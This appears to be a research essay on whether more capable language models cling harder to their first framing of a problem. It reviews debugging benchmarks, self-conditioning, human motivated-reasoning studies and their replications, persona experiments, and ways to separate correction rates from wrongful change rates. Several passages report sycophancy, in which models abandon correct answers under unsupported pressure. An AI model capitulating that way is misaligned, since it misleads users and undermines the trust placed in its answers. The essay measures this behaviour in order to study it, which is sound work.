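# Do more capable language models become more entrenched in their initial framing?

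## The question and what it could mean

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a problem, it often settles early on one reading of the problem and bases the rest of its answer on it. Entrenchment means holding to that initial reading more firmly than the evidence warrants. Some studies suggest that intelligence makes people better at defending the view they began with. Whether greater capability has a similar effect on language models is an open question, and it is hard to state precisely because both "entrenched" and "more capable" can mean several things.

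One debugging example comes from ZooKeeper, a program that keeps a group of servers in agreement about shared data. An old bug report describes three servers that end up disagreeing. Server C writes a change to its log on disk, but servers A and B restart before the change reaches them and form a new majority without C. Then C restarts, replays the change from its log, and holds data that the other two lack. The fault is in the routine that shuts a server down, which keeps the in-memory database alive across the restart, so the stale copy survives into the next election. But much of the report is about leader election and the "quorum" (the majority that must agree), so the obvious place to look is the directory of quorum code, which doesn't contain the fault.

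*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models this report and the source code, along with 119 other real faults from large distributed systems. Two attempts by the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, began with similar searches about the retained database but reached different conclusions. In one, the model went deeper into the code that loads and synchronises data, and blamed synchronisation. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown routine and found the fault. In failed attempts on this bug, models often limited their search to the quorum directory early. The right file was not in that directory, so keyword searches could no longer find it, but the models found enough there to construct a coherent but wrong explanation about elections.

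### How earlier text shapes later text

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its input at each step is all the text so far, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. Once a model has written that the fault is in the quorum code, that sentence is part of the input for everything it writes afterward, just as the bug report is.

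In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's own earlier text affects its later answers. They used a task that needs no insight, in which the model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

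After a model learns to predict text, developers use post-training to adapt it to follow instructions, suit human preferences or reason. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.

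*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually simple version of the recipe. Researchers took a base model, trained only to predict text, and rewarded it for accurate answers in the required format. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer without any reward for length, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

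An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as search or code execution. Every command and result is added to the text it works from. Its early choices therefore determine both what it has written and what evidence it sees, which is how the agent got stuck in the quorum directory.

### Frames, and when holding one becomes entrenchment

The idea of a frame comes from research on how people make sense of confusing situations. According to *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), Klein and colleagues argued in 2007 that people explain things by fitting them into a structure that links them, and that this structure directs attention to some data over others. For a language model, a frame is the starting interpretation of a problem: what it is about, which explanations are considered and what would count as an answer. In the failed ZooKeeper attempt, the problem was about servers out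 of step, the explanations considered were all in the synchronisation code, and a faulty block of that code would count as an answer.

Anyone searching millions of lines of code needs a frame, so having one is not a defect. A model can also guess wrong at first without being entrenched. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026), a field study of a coding agent in eight database incidents at a large company, shows why this distinction matters. In one incident, a queue was draining too slowly, and the agent proposed six wrong causes before it reached the real one. It showed very little entrenchment despite these errors, because it dropped each idea when a measurement refuted it. In another, the agent seized on a real but outdated problem from weeks earlier, which looks more like entrenchment.

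Pinto judged that the wrong hypotheses in these incidents fitted what the agent had seen at the time. But in four of the incidents, evidence against the wrong hypothesis was readily available, and the agent had not looked or had misread it. The agent perhaps did not hold its hypothesis too firmly given the evidence in its context, but it did given the evidence it could easily have fetched. This second failing is called premature commitment, in which an agent settles on one interpretation before it has gathered or used the evidence that would change its path.

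Consistency alone also doesn't show whether a model's answer is right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions. It was right every time on 64 and wrong every time on 23. When they compared the model's internal states across runs, they found no reliable difference between questions it consistently got right and questions where it kept returning to the same wrong answer.

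The debugging traces raise a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues found that the final diagnosis lay outside the first two source files an agent opened in only 26 of 124 runs (21.0%), which they interpret as a sign of lock-in. But only 9 of those 26 runs were among the 80 that succeeded, while the other 17 were among the 44 that failed. Agents that moved away from their first files failed more often, presumably because those bugs were harder. We therefore can't learn much from how often a model moves on without knowing whether it should have.

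*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the phrase "belief entrenchment" to language models and reports that such entrenchment is associated with less accurate forecasts. "Belief" here means a probability or confidence taken from what the model writes, and the term does not imply anything about the model's inner state.

### Where the first frame comes from

The frame is often in the prompt. The ZooKeeper report supplied one by focusing on elections, and users also state frames outright. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes? (2025)*, a study of programmers who debugged with a model's help, warns against framings such as "the bug must be in the contract" (the contract is the formal statement of what the code should do). A prompt can also contain a number irrelevant to the answer. When that number pulls a later estimate toward it, the effect is called anchoring.

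A frame can also come from training, when a problem resembles a famous one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alters the classic puzzle about breeding rabbits, whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence, by making the rabbits "permanently infertile". The right answer is that the population never changes. Although the prompt was clear, a reasoning model took the phrase to mean temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence. The paper scores such cases only where the model shows signs of having registered the altered condition, to separate rigidity from misreading.

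The initial framing could also be the model's own first answer, which it may keep when a user objects or when it checks its work. That first answer is hard to identify. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested which action an agent would choose at successive points in its reasoning. The agent's preference switched about six times on average before settling, and it settled a median of 523 tokens before the written text committed to an action. The first written answer may therefore appear well after the model has made its choice, and the model's earliest preference is usually not its final one.

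In a long task, the frame may be a working hypothesis that the agent formed along the way. Unlike a first answer, this hypothesis guides what evidence the agent gathers, so an agent that asks only about elections, for example, will mostly learn about elections.

A model can resist one of these sources because another influences it more strongly. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models give way to it even when they are accurate. A test that plants a misleading number would score the confidently wrong model as open-minded, even though it resisted the number because it was more strongly attached to its own error.

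### Four meanings of "more capable"

A more capable model can be a larger one, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters, or one that has had reasoning training. It can also be the same model with more thinking time, which lets it write more before answering. Or it can belong to a newer generation, in which case its size, data and post-training may all have changed together. These differences used to occur together more often than they do now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use rather than from size alone, so a newer model is not reliably a larger one.

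A finding about one kind of capability can be badly misleading about another, as work on self-conditioning shows. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were no less prone to it, and the effect persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Prompting ordinary models to write out a chain of thought did not remove it either. But the effect disappeared when the researchers turned on the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models, which had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason, even when the history consisted entirely of wrong answers.

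This fix may work on fewer tasks than it seems to. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too. Ignoring past errors works for a running total because its parts are easy to recompute. But an agent halfway through a long investigation has to use its history, and it's a separate question whether it would revise a bad conclusion.

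Reasoning training may also have the opposite effect. On altered mathematics problems, Jang and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored below Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, although the error ranges overlap. Thinking time is a separate factor, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that no amount of extra deliberation changed anchoring in its experiments.

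### Why entrenchment might grow

When a clue seems to conflict with its initial framing, a capable model can often find an explanation that makes the clue fit. The ZooKeeper diagnosis was dangerous because it was coherent in this way. A weaker model might fail to reconcile the clue with the framing, and the failure would be visible.

More capable models have also learned more, and knowledge brings habits. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) notes that deep expertise can steer people's attention towards familiar solutions before they consider others. Similarly, a model trained on many copies of the rabbit puzzle has a strong reason to expect Fibonacci. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three base Qwen3 models, of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions. The larger models showed more premature confidence, meaning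 that they settled on an answer earlier in the chain of thought and used the rest to justify it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because all three models are small and a model that has learned the relevant chemistry can reasonably settle early.

Finally, when a model thinks for longer or works on longer tasks, it has more of its own text to stay consistent with. If a wrong idea appears in the first paragraph of a long chain of thought, the model has that idea in its input when it writes every later paragraph.

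### Why entrenchment might shrink

The same skills could instead make a model more willing to revise its frame. To notice that a clue fits badly, a model has to work out what its frame would have predicted, which is hard and which more capable models should do better. Reinforcement learning on correct answers should also reward going back when an approach fails. DeepSeek's model wrote "wait" more often as training went on, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence, since a model can write "wait", go over the problem again and return to where it started.

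Capable models should also be better at thinking of alternatives, and a hypothesis is hard to abandon without one, even when it looks poor. In one experiment, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents material containing a plausible but wrong explanation of a bug. Some agents examined the relevant evidence and formed their own hypotheses, while others followed the wrong explanation or were partly swayed by it.

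A model with well-calibrated confidence would be less confident in an initial framing based on a single error message than in a well-supported one. It would therefore revise the weakly supported framing more readily, which is the desired behavior.

Much of the disagreement is about what a model does after it detects that its initial framing doesn't fit the problem. It can drop the framing or patch it, and greater capability helps with both. Which it does presumably depends on training. Rewarding correct answers favours dropping a bad framing, provided that enough training problems have a plausible first approach that fails. If the first approach nearly always works in training, the same reward favours persisting with it.

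### What each case predicts

Overall accuracy can rise with capability in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose an older model starts in the wrong frame on 40 problems out of 100 and escapes it on 20 of those, while a newer model starts in the wrong frame on 15 and escapes it on 5. If neither model abandons a right frame, the newer one gets 90 answers correct and the older one gets 80. But the newer model escapes a wrong frame only a third of the time, compared with half the time for the older model.

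On bug reports with neither a code reference nor a usable crash trace, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex located 44.9% of the faulty code and the newer GPT-6 Astra located 65.6%. The newer model may have recovered better from bad starts, or it may have made fewer of them.

Even the escape rates in the invented example would not show whether entrenchment grows or shrinks with capability, because the newer model's 15 bad starts are probably on the most misleading problems. Answering that requires starting both models in the same wrong frame and giving them the same contrary evidence. If entrenchment grows, the more capable model should leave that frame less often and spend more of its text explaining the evidence away. If entrenchment shrinks, it should leave the wrong frame more often but still keep correct frames when the objections are weak. The test needs to include correct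 frames because a model that gives in to every objection would also leave wrong frames more often.

The predictions also concern different kinds of capability. The argument from prior knowledge is mainly about size and model generation, and it applies most strongly to familiar problems. The argument from self-written text is about thinking time and long agent tasks. Reasoning training could strengthen both the ability to notice misfits and the tendency to explain them away. So a larger model could be more entrenched in the textbook version of a puzzle, while a reasoning-trained model could be less bound by its own earlier mistakes.

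## What studies of people found, and what happens when models take the same tests

Much of the suspicion that intelligence helps people defend the view they started with comes from one experiment. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations for why Americans still disagree about issues such as gun control when evidence is widely available. One is that most people understand the evidence poorly, in which case people who are good with numbers should disagree less. The other is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one has a stake in. If people want to agree with their political group, those who are good with numbers are better able to reason their way to the group's view, so they should disagree more.

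### The motivated numeracy experiment

Each participant read about an invented study and looked at a table of four numbers. One version of the study tested a new skin cream. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, reused the task and give the numbers:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

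The participant had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people compare the 223 cream users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better. Either comparison suggests that the cream works, but both ignore the difference in group size. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 who didn't, so the cream users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. A second version swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer without changing the arithmetic.

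The other two versions used the same numbers for a political topic, gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime fell or rose. Read correctly, the table showed that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,111 American adults for the study in the spring of 2013. They also answered nine questions that measure numeracy, and got 3.7 right on average. Most people misread the table, and 59% chose the wrong answer. In the skin cream version of the problem, more numerate people did better whichever answer was right, though only 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly. Among the top tenth, 75% did. In the gun control version, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

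The researchers measured polarisation by using a statistical model to compare people who answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven correctly. Those with three correct answers were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. For those with seven, the gap was 45 points. The skin-cream table produced no such partisan gap in either group. So polarisation was greatest among the most numerate, although the 20-point difference between the gaps is imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

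Nearly all of that difference came from tables whose correct answer people welcomed. On those tables, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate ones by 32. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages shrank to 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the harder arithmetic only when they disliked the quick answer, and otherwise accepted it and got the table wrong like everyone else.

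The numerate participants used their skill to find correct answers, but they used it unevenly. This is less sinister than the popular version of the finding, in which clever people twist the data. The experiment also didn't show anyone evidence against an answer they had already given. It measured who makes the effort to check, and a person who checks unevenly might still change their mind when someone shows them the percentages.

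Kahan and colleagues also argue that this behaviour makes sense for the individual. Their whole account depends on the social risk of holding the wrong opinion. One person's opinion about handguns has no effect on crime, but the wrong one can lose that person the trust of friends and colleagues.

### Replications

Other teams have mostly failed to replicate the pattern. Persson and colleagues ran a direct replication with 3,000 participants, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and committed to their analysis in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, it found no general tendency for numeracy to change the effect of ideology. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand class this replication's results as mixed. They list two other mixed results, six failures, and one success by an independent team,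 in Australia.

The original researchers objected that the failed replications used small convenience samples, which do not represent typical Americans. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues used AmeriSpeak, a panel built by random sampling of the US population, after one of the original authors confirmed that it was representative enough. Their 2,355 participants each read a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Each table used the same four numbers as the original experiment.

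People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer was welcome (a coefficient of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original result, though the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Only the results on taxation leaned the way Kahan's theory predicts, and that effect was not significant either.

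I'd be wary of any argument about language models that still treats the 2017 finding as settled.

 
### A pattern that needs no motive

Even if the original pattern were solid, it would not prove a motive. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a study of handgun bans will show less crime, and their quick reading of such tables is right 70% of the time. If the quick reading shows less crime, their confidence rises to about 90%, and they have little reason to look again. If it shows more crime, there is still a 63% chance that the table really shows less, so they probably misread it and should check. Someone good at arithmetic will then find the mistake. A person who wants only to be right would therefore produce the lopsided checking in Kahan's data.

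Experiments that record participants' party but not their factual beliefs cannot separate the two explanations, because party and belief usually go together. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, ran three studies that measured both. Party identity affected how people reasoned, but greater cognitive sophistication did not strengthen that effect. It did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior factual beliefs.

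Yu and Opfer gave the table task to 1,000 American adults and, like most other researchers, found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by politics. They had also asked everyone beforehand what they expected the skin cream or the gun law to do. When they grouped people by those expectations, numeracy helped more with tables that agreed with the expectation, for skin cream as well as for guns. Few people have a political identity to protect on skin cream, so politics probably doesn't explain that result. The analysis was unplanned, and overall accuracy was 49.9%, about what guessing would give, so it is limited evidence on its own.

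These comparisons are all between different people, and numerate people differ from others in knowledge as well as reasoning ability. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, avoided this problem by varying how much time and attention people had to think. Participants rated arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Some had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while they read and answer within 28 seconds, while the others could take their time. The first of the two studies recruited 1,007 Americans.

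Time to think brought people's ratings closer to what they already believed, but it did not make party matter more. In the first study, when people could think freely, those who accepted climate change agreed with the sceptical arguments 8.1 points less, and those who rejected it agreed 13.2 points more. Arguments in favour of climate change showed no such effect, perhaps because people had heard them before and had already formed an opinion. The effect of thinking was generally larger for unfamiliar arguments.

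Extra thought therefore led the people who rejected climate change further from the truth. Bago and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether these people were rationalising or reasoning honestly from a bad starting point. Their experiment is the nearest human counterpart to giving one language model more thinking time, whereas Kahan's comparison of more and less numerate people is closer to comparing two different models.

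One experiment did ask people to reconsider. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found motivated reasoning in general but no extra effect of numeracy. They also showed participants competing interpretations of the same table. According to *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research project, highly numerate people were more likely to adjust their reading in response. Presumably they could see which interpretation was sound. Of the findings here, this one bears most directly on entrenchment, and it suggests that more able people are less entrenched.

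### Ability and other biases

Myside bias is the tendency to judge or produce evidence in favour of one's own prior view. In a typical test, people list arguments about a public question, and most list more for their own side. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed this research in 2013 and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. More intelligent people are about as one-sided as anyone else, but not more so.

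The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot. But people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so we can learn little about how people reason from how objective they think they are.

In people, anchoring on an irrelevant number either has no clear relation to cognitive ability or weakens as ability rises. In 2009, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz measured ability with a short test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, and found no clear relation. In 2010, Bergman and colleagues repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary number shifts the price people will pay for ordinary goods. The shift was smaller among people with higher cognitive ability, but it did not disappear.

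The best evidence on fixation, in which a familiar solution stops someone from finding a better one, comes from studies of chess players. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players positions with a well-known winning method and a shorter, less familiar win. In their 2008 study, the familiar method kept even experts from seeing the shorter one, and cut their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was weaker in stronger players. In related work the same year, they tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution reported that they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one.

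Studies of people do not support a general rule that intelligence entrenches them. Ability usually improves accuracy, including on political questions. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* found that reasoning ability generally went with beliefs that agree with science, and found only weak evidence that it widened partisan disagreement. But ability does not stop people from being one-sided, and both ability and time to think can make people rely more on what they already believe. Whether that helps or hurts them depends on whether those beliefs are sound.

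The findings about people's prior beliefs apply more easily to language models than the findings about their motives. A model has learned a great deal before it reads any prompt, and it can weigh new evidence against that learning without having a stake in the outcome.

### Giving models the same motives

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether the cues that motivate people also affect models. They gave models the same information, cues and questions used in four American studies of political opinion, which had 8,558 human participants in total. The first study concerned an energy law, the second fracking and carbon nanotubes, the third oil drilling and an immigration bill, and the fourth tax cuts and a student bill. In the energy study, some people learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which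 pushes them towards the party's position. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion, which is meant to encourage accuracy.

The researchers tested ten models, one ordinary model and one reasoning model from each of five families. They compared the average answers of models and people across the conditions of each study using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They dropped a model from an analysis if more than a tenth of its answers were missing in any condition. The table shows each model's average correlation with people and the number of studies included in that average.

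| Family | Ordinary model | Average (studies) | Reasoning model | Average (studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.240 (4) | o3-mini | 0.172 (4) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.025 (2) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (1) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | −0.084 (2) | Claude 4.5 Haiku | none (0) |
| Mistral | Mistral 8x7B | 0.424 (1) | Mistral Small 4 | 0.259 (2) |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.224 (4) | Qwen3-8B | 0.265 (2) |

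No model came close to the human pattern in any study. The highest correlation was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.258 on oil drilling and immigration. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not make them more human-like.

Reasoning training made no consistent difference. Only the OpenAI pair, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, has results for all four studies. In the drilling and immigration study, o3-mini matched the direction of the human change of opinion in 54% of conditions, against 17% for GPT-4o mini. In the energy study, o3-mini matched it in 50% and GPT-4o mini in 64%. The models within a pair also differ in more than reasoning training. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for instance, is much newer than Claude 3 Haiku. All ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

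Missing answers weaken the comparison further. Reasoning models are missing from 11 analyses and ordinary models from 7, and four of the five reasoning models are missing from at least two studies. Pate and colleagues suspect an internal mechanism that stops models from answering, and the rate of missing answers did vary with the information in the prompt. Length limits may also have contributed. In early trials, the reasoning models often failed to answer within 1,000 tokens, so the researchers raised their limit to 2,000. If a model doesn't answer the most divisive questions, the results can't show how it would have reasoned about them.

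Two of the studies also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side, so Pate and colleagues could check whether a model's opinion matched its own ratings. In three of the four cases where a pair of models can be compared, the reasoning model was more consistent. On the tax and student bills, o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o mini 0.388. Higher scores don't establish that reasoning models follow the arguments more faithfully, because someone who decides first and then rates the arguments for that side as strong also scores high. People scored 0.904 on the same measure in a study where party loyalty affected both their opinions and their ratings.

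The experiment shows that these cues do not affect models as they affect people. This is hardly surprising, since one cue is a warning about having to justify one's party affiliation, and a model has no party. The models could still be biased, because a model can lean the same way under every cue.

### Whether a persona has a stake

Researchers have tried to supply the missing political party by giving the model a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning* (2025), Dash, Reymond and colleagues tested eight models with eight personas that varied in politics and other social attributes. Their tests included the gun-control table. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Personas also made models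 up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

Those are the largest effects across the models, so they cannot show whether the effect grows with size, reasoning training or model generation. The result does not extend to every task. In the fracking and nanotube study, Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic personas, and the models still did not respond to the cues as people did.

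The gun-control result has a simpler explanation than motivated reasoning, which is that the model is imitating the kind of person it was told to be. Kahan's participants risked losing the good opinion of people they depend on, but a model told to answer as a conservative Republican faces no such risk. People who support gun rights more often write that gun bans fail, so a faithful imitation of such a person will include that claim, even when that means misreading the table.

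Personas with no position to defend provide similar evidence. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tasks when they played a physically disabled person than an able-bodied one. Being disabled gives no one a reason to want to answer incorrectly. The models were acting out a stereotype, and they may do the same when they play a partisan.

If post-training rewarded a model for staying in character, the model has learned to avoid answers that break the character, which could be seen as a kind of stake. That pressure is to fit the whole role, so it would favour a wrong answer about handguns only as far as the model predicts that the character would give one, and would equally favour a right answer if the character is good at statistics.

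Biased answers mislead readers whether the bias comes from the persona or the model itself, but the distinction matters for the question of capability. A more capable model should be better at imitating people, including their prejudices. Its persona could therefore become more partisan from one generation to the next without the model itself becoming more attached to its initial framing.

Models may also portray some motives better than others. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven model families on 600 questions about what drives people in everyday situations. Even the most advanced models fell short of human-like answers, and they struggled particularly with love and belonging. Belonging is the central motive in Kahan's account, so a model might reproduce a party's opinions quite well and still miss the social pressure that keeps people loyal to them.

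A fairer test would have the model play the part and ask it separately what this person would conclude from the table and what the table shows. If the model gives a partisan answer to the first question and the correct answer to the second, it is portraying the character's bias. If it also gets the second question wrong, and mostly when the correct answer is unwelcome to the character, then the persona has affected how it reads the evidence.

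The table would also need to change. It worked on people because 59% of them got it wrong. A model that calculates both percentages every time will score perfectly on both the welcome and unwelcome versions, so a more capable model could look less biased simply because the arithmetic is easy for it. More capable models need harder arithmetic. They also need new numbers, because Stagnaro and colleagues and Yu and Opfer both reused the original four, and a recent model may have learned the answer along with the question.

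## Telling entrenchment from justified confidence

A model that is usually right should change fewer of its answers when challenged. Counting changed answers is the easiest way to measure entrenchment, but the count is therefore misleading when models differ in accuracy.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Someone then challenges every answer, giving good reasons when the answer is wrong and bad reasons when it is right. Both models change 60% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones.

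| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong first answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers changed (60%) | 24 | 6 |
| Right answers changed (20%) | 12 | 18 |
| All answers changed | 36 | 24 |

B changes a third fewer answers than A, although the two respond to challenges identically. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the rate at which a model changes wrong answers and *w* the rate at which it changes right ones, then the share it changes overall is

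(1 − *a*)*c* + *aw* = *c* − *a*(*c* − *w*)

Whenever *c* is larger than *w*, this share falls as accuracy rises. So if larger size, reasoning training, more thinking time or a newer generation makes a model more accurate, it also makes the model look more entrenched on this measure.

Final accuracy is also misleading. If every changed wrong answer becomes right, A goes from 60 right answers to 72 after the challenges, and B drops from 90 to 78. B loses accuracy only because it started with more right answers to lose.

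### Two rates instead of one

The remedy is to count changes to right and wrong answers separately. The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers that a model changes when given good reason to. The wrongful change rate is the share of right first answers that it changes when given bad reason to. In the example, both models have a correction rate of 60% and a wrongful change rate of 20%, so the false difference between them disappears.

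Telling entrenchment from justified confidence requires both the correction rate and the wrongful change rate, because a model can get a perfect correction rate by accepting whatever it read last, or a wrongful change rate of zero by never changing an answer. Stubbornness and pliability are separate errors, so the same model can make both.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found models that gave up right answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown evidence. When a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer without evidence and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a reference note with evidence for the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 43.7% of its right answers but corrected only 15.6% of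 its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave up 22.6% and corrected 7.3%.

Training a model to keep its right answers can also make it keep wrong ones. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced the rate at which it abandoned right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by about 50 points. The training would have looked successful if only the first rate had been measured.

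Debates between copies of a model give a real example of how counting revisions can mislead. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question, discussed it for three rounds and settled it by majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Llama's groups lost 8.46% of their correct majorities, while Sonnet's lost 2.15%.

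Li and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if every group in their 6,925 debates had kept its first majority answer. That would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong, but also 804 from wrong to right. The reasons in these debates came from the models themselves and varied in quality, so the figures only approximate the two rates defined above.

A model can also withdraw its answer without offering another. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* that counting these withdrawals as changes of answer can reverse a comparison. In at least half of the apparent withdrawals in their data, the model was replying to the wording of the objection and hadn't really reconsidered the question. Results tables therefore need a separate column for withdrawals.

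Their main result on capability compares right answers lost after an objection with wrong answers repaired. The ratio of lost to repaired fell from 5.0 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.7 in the largest (14 billion), and from 3.6 to 1.0 in the Llama models between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the ratio falls whether a model loses fewer right answers or repairs more wrong ones, so the ratio alone doesn't show which error became less common.

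The repairs also rest on few questions. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only questions that a simple text match marked as answered correctly. A stricter automated judge then accepted 345 of the 381 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which left only 36 where a repair was possible. The judge also made mistakes. A human reader checked 80 answers that it had marked incorrect, from two of the smaller models, and found that 14 were correct.

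### How far a belief should move

A low correction rate shows entrenchment only if the model had good enough reasons to change its answer. Ma and colleagues built their TruthfulQA notes from retrieved Wikipedia pages, and some of those notes may have been too weak to justify a change. Judging this requires a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

Bayes' rule is that standard, and it's easiest to use with odds. A belief held at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a fault is in the network code, and a diagnostic test comes back negative. The test is negative 10% of the time when the network code is at fault and 60% of the time when it isn't, so this result is six times likelier if the belief is false. The rule is to divide the odds by six:

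9 ÷ 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.6, so the model should now be 60% sure.

Suppose the model stops at 0.8 instead, which is odds of 4 to 1. The fair way to measure the shortfall is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because a given piece of evidence shifts log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting belief. The evidence warranted a shift of ln 6 = 1.79, and the model moved by ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81, about 45% of that.

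Measuring changes in belief in percentage points can make justified confidence look like entrenchment. The same negative test should lower a belief of 0.9 to 0.6, but a belief of 0.99 only to about 0.94. A model that starts out more confident should therefore move fewer points even when it weighs the evidence perfectly. This is another form of the accuracy problem.

Updating less than the evidence warrants is also not enough to show entrenchment. A model might move only 45% as far as it should in every case, including when the evidence supports its current view, which would make it slow to update in general. To distinguish the two, a tester needs equally strong evidence for and against the model's frame. An entrenched model will move less in response to the evidence against it.

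The example works because the test's error rates are known. When they aren't, researchers can ask the model to estimate them. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a patient's record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The models' second probabilities differed substantially from the calculated ones, and for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

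This test can't detect entrenchment, because Pal and colleagues measured error as the squared distance from the calculated answer, which doesn't show whether a model moved too little or too far. The likelihood of a whole set of blood measurements is also hard to estimate, so some of the error may lie in the calculated answer.

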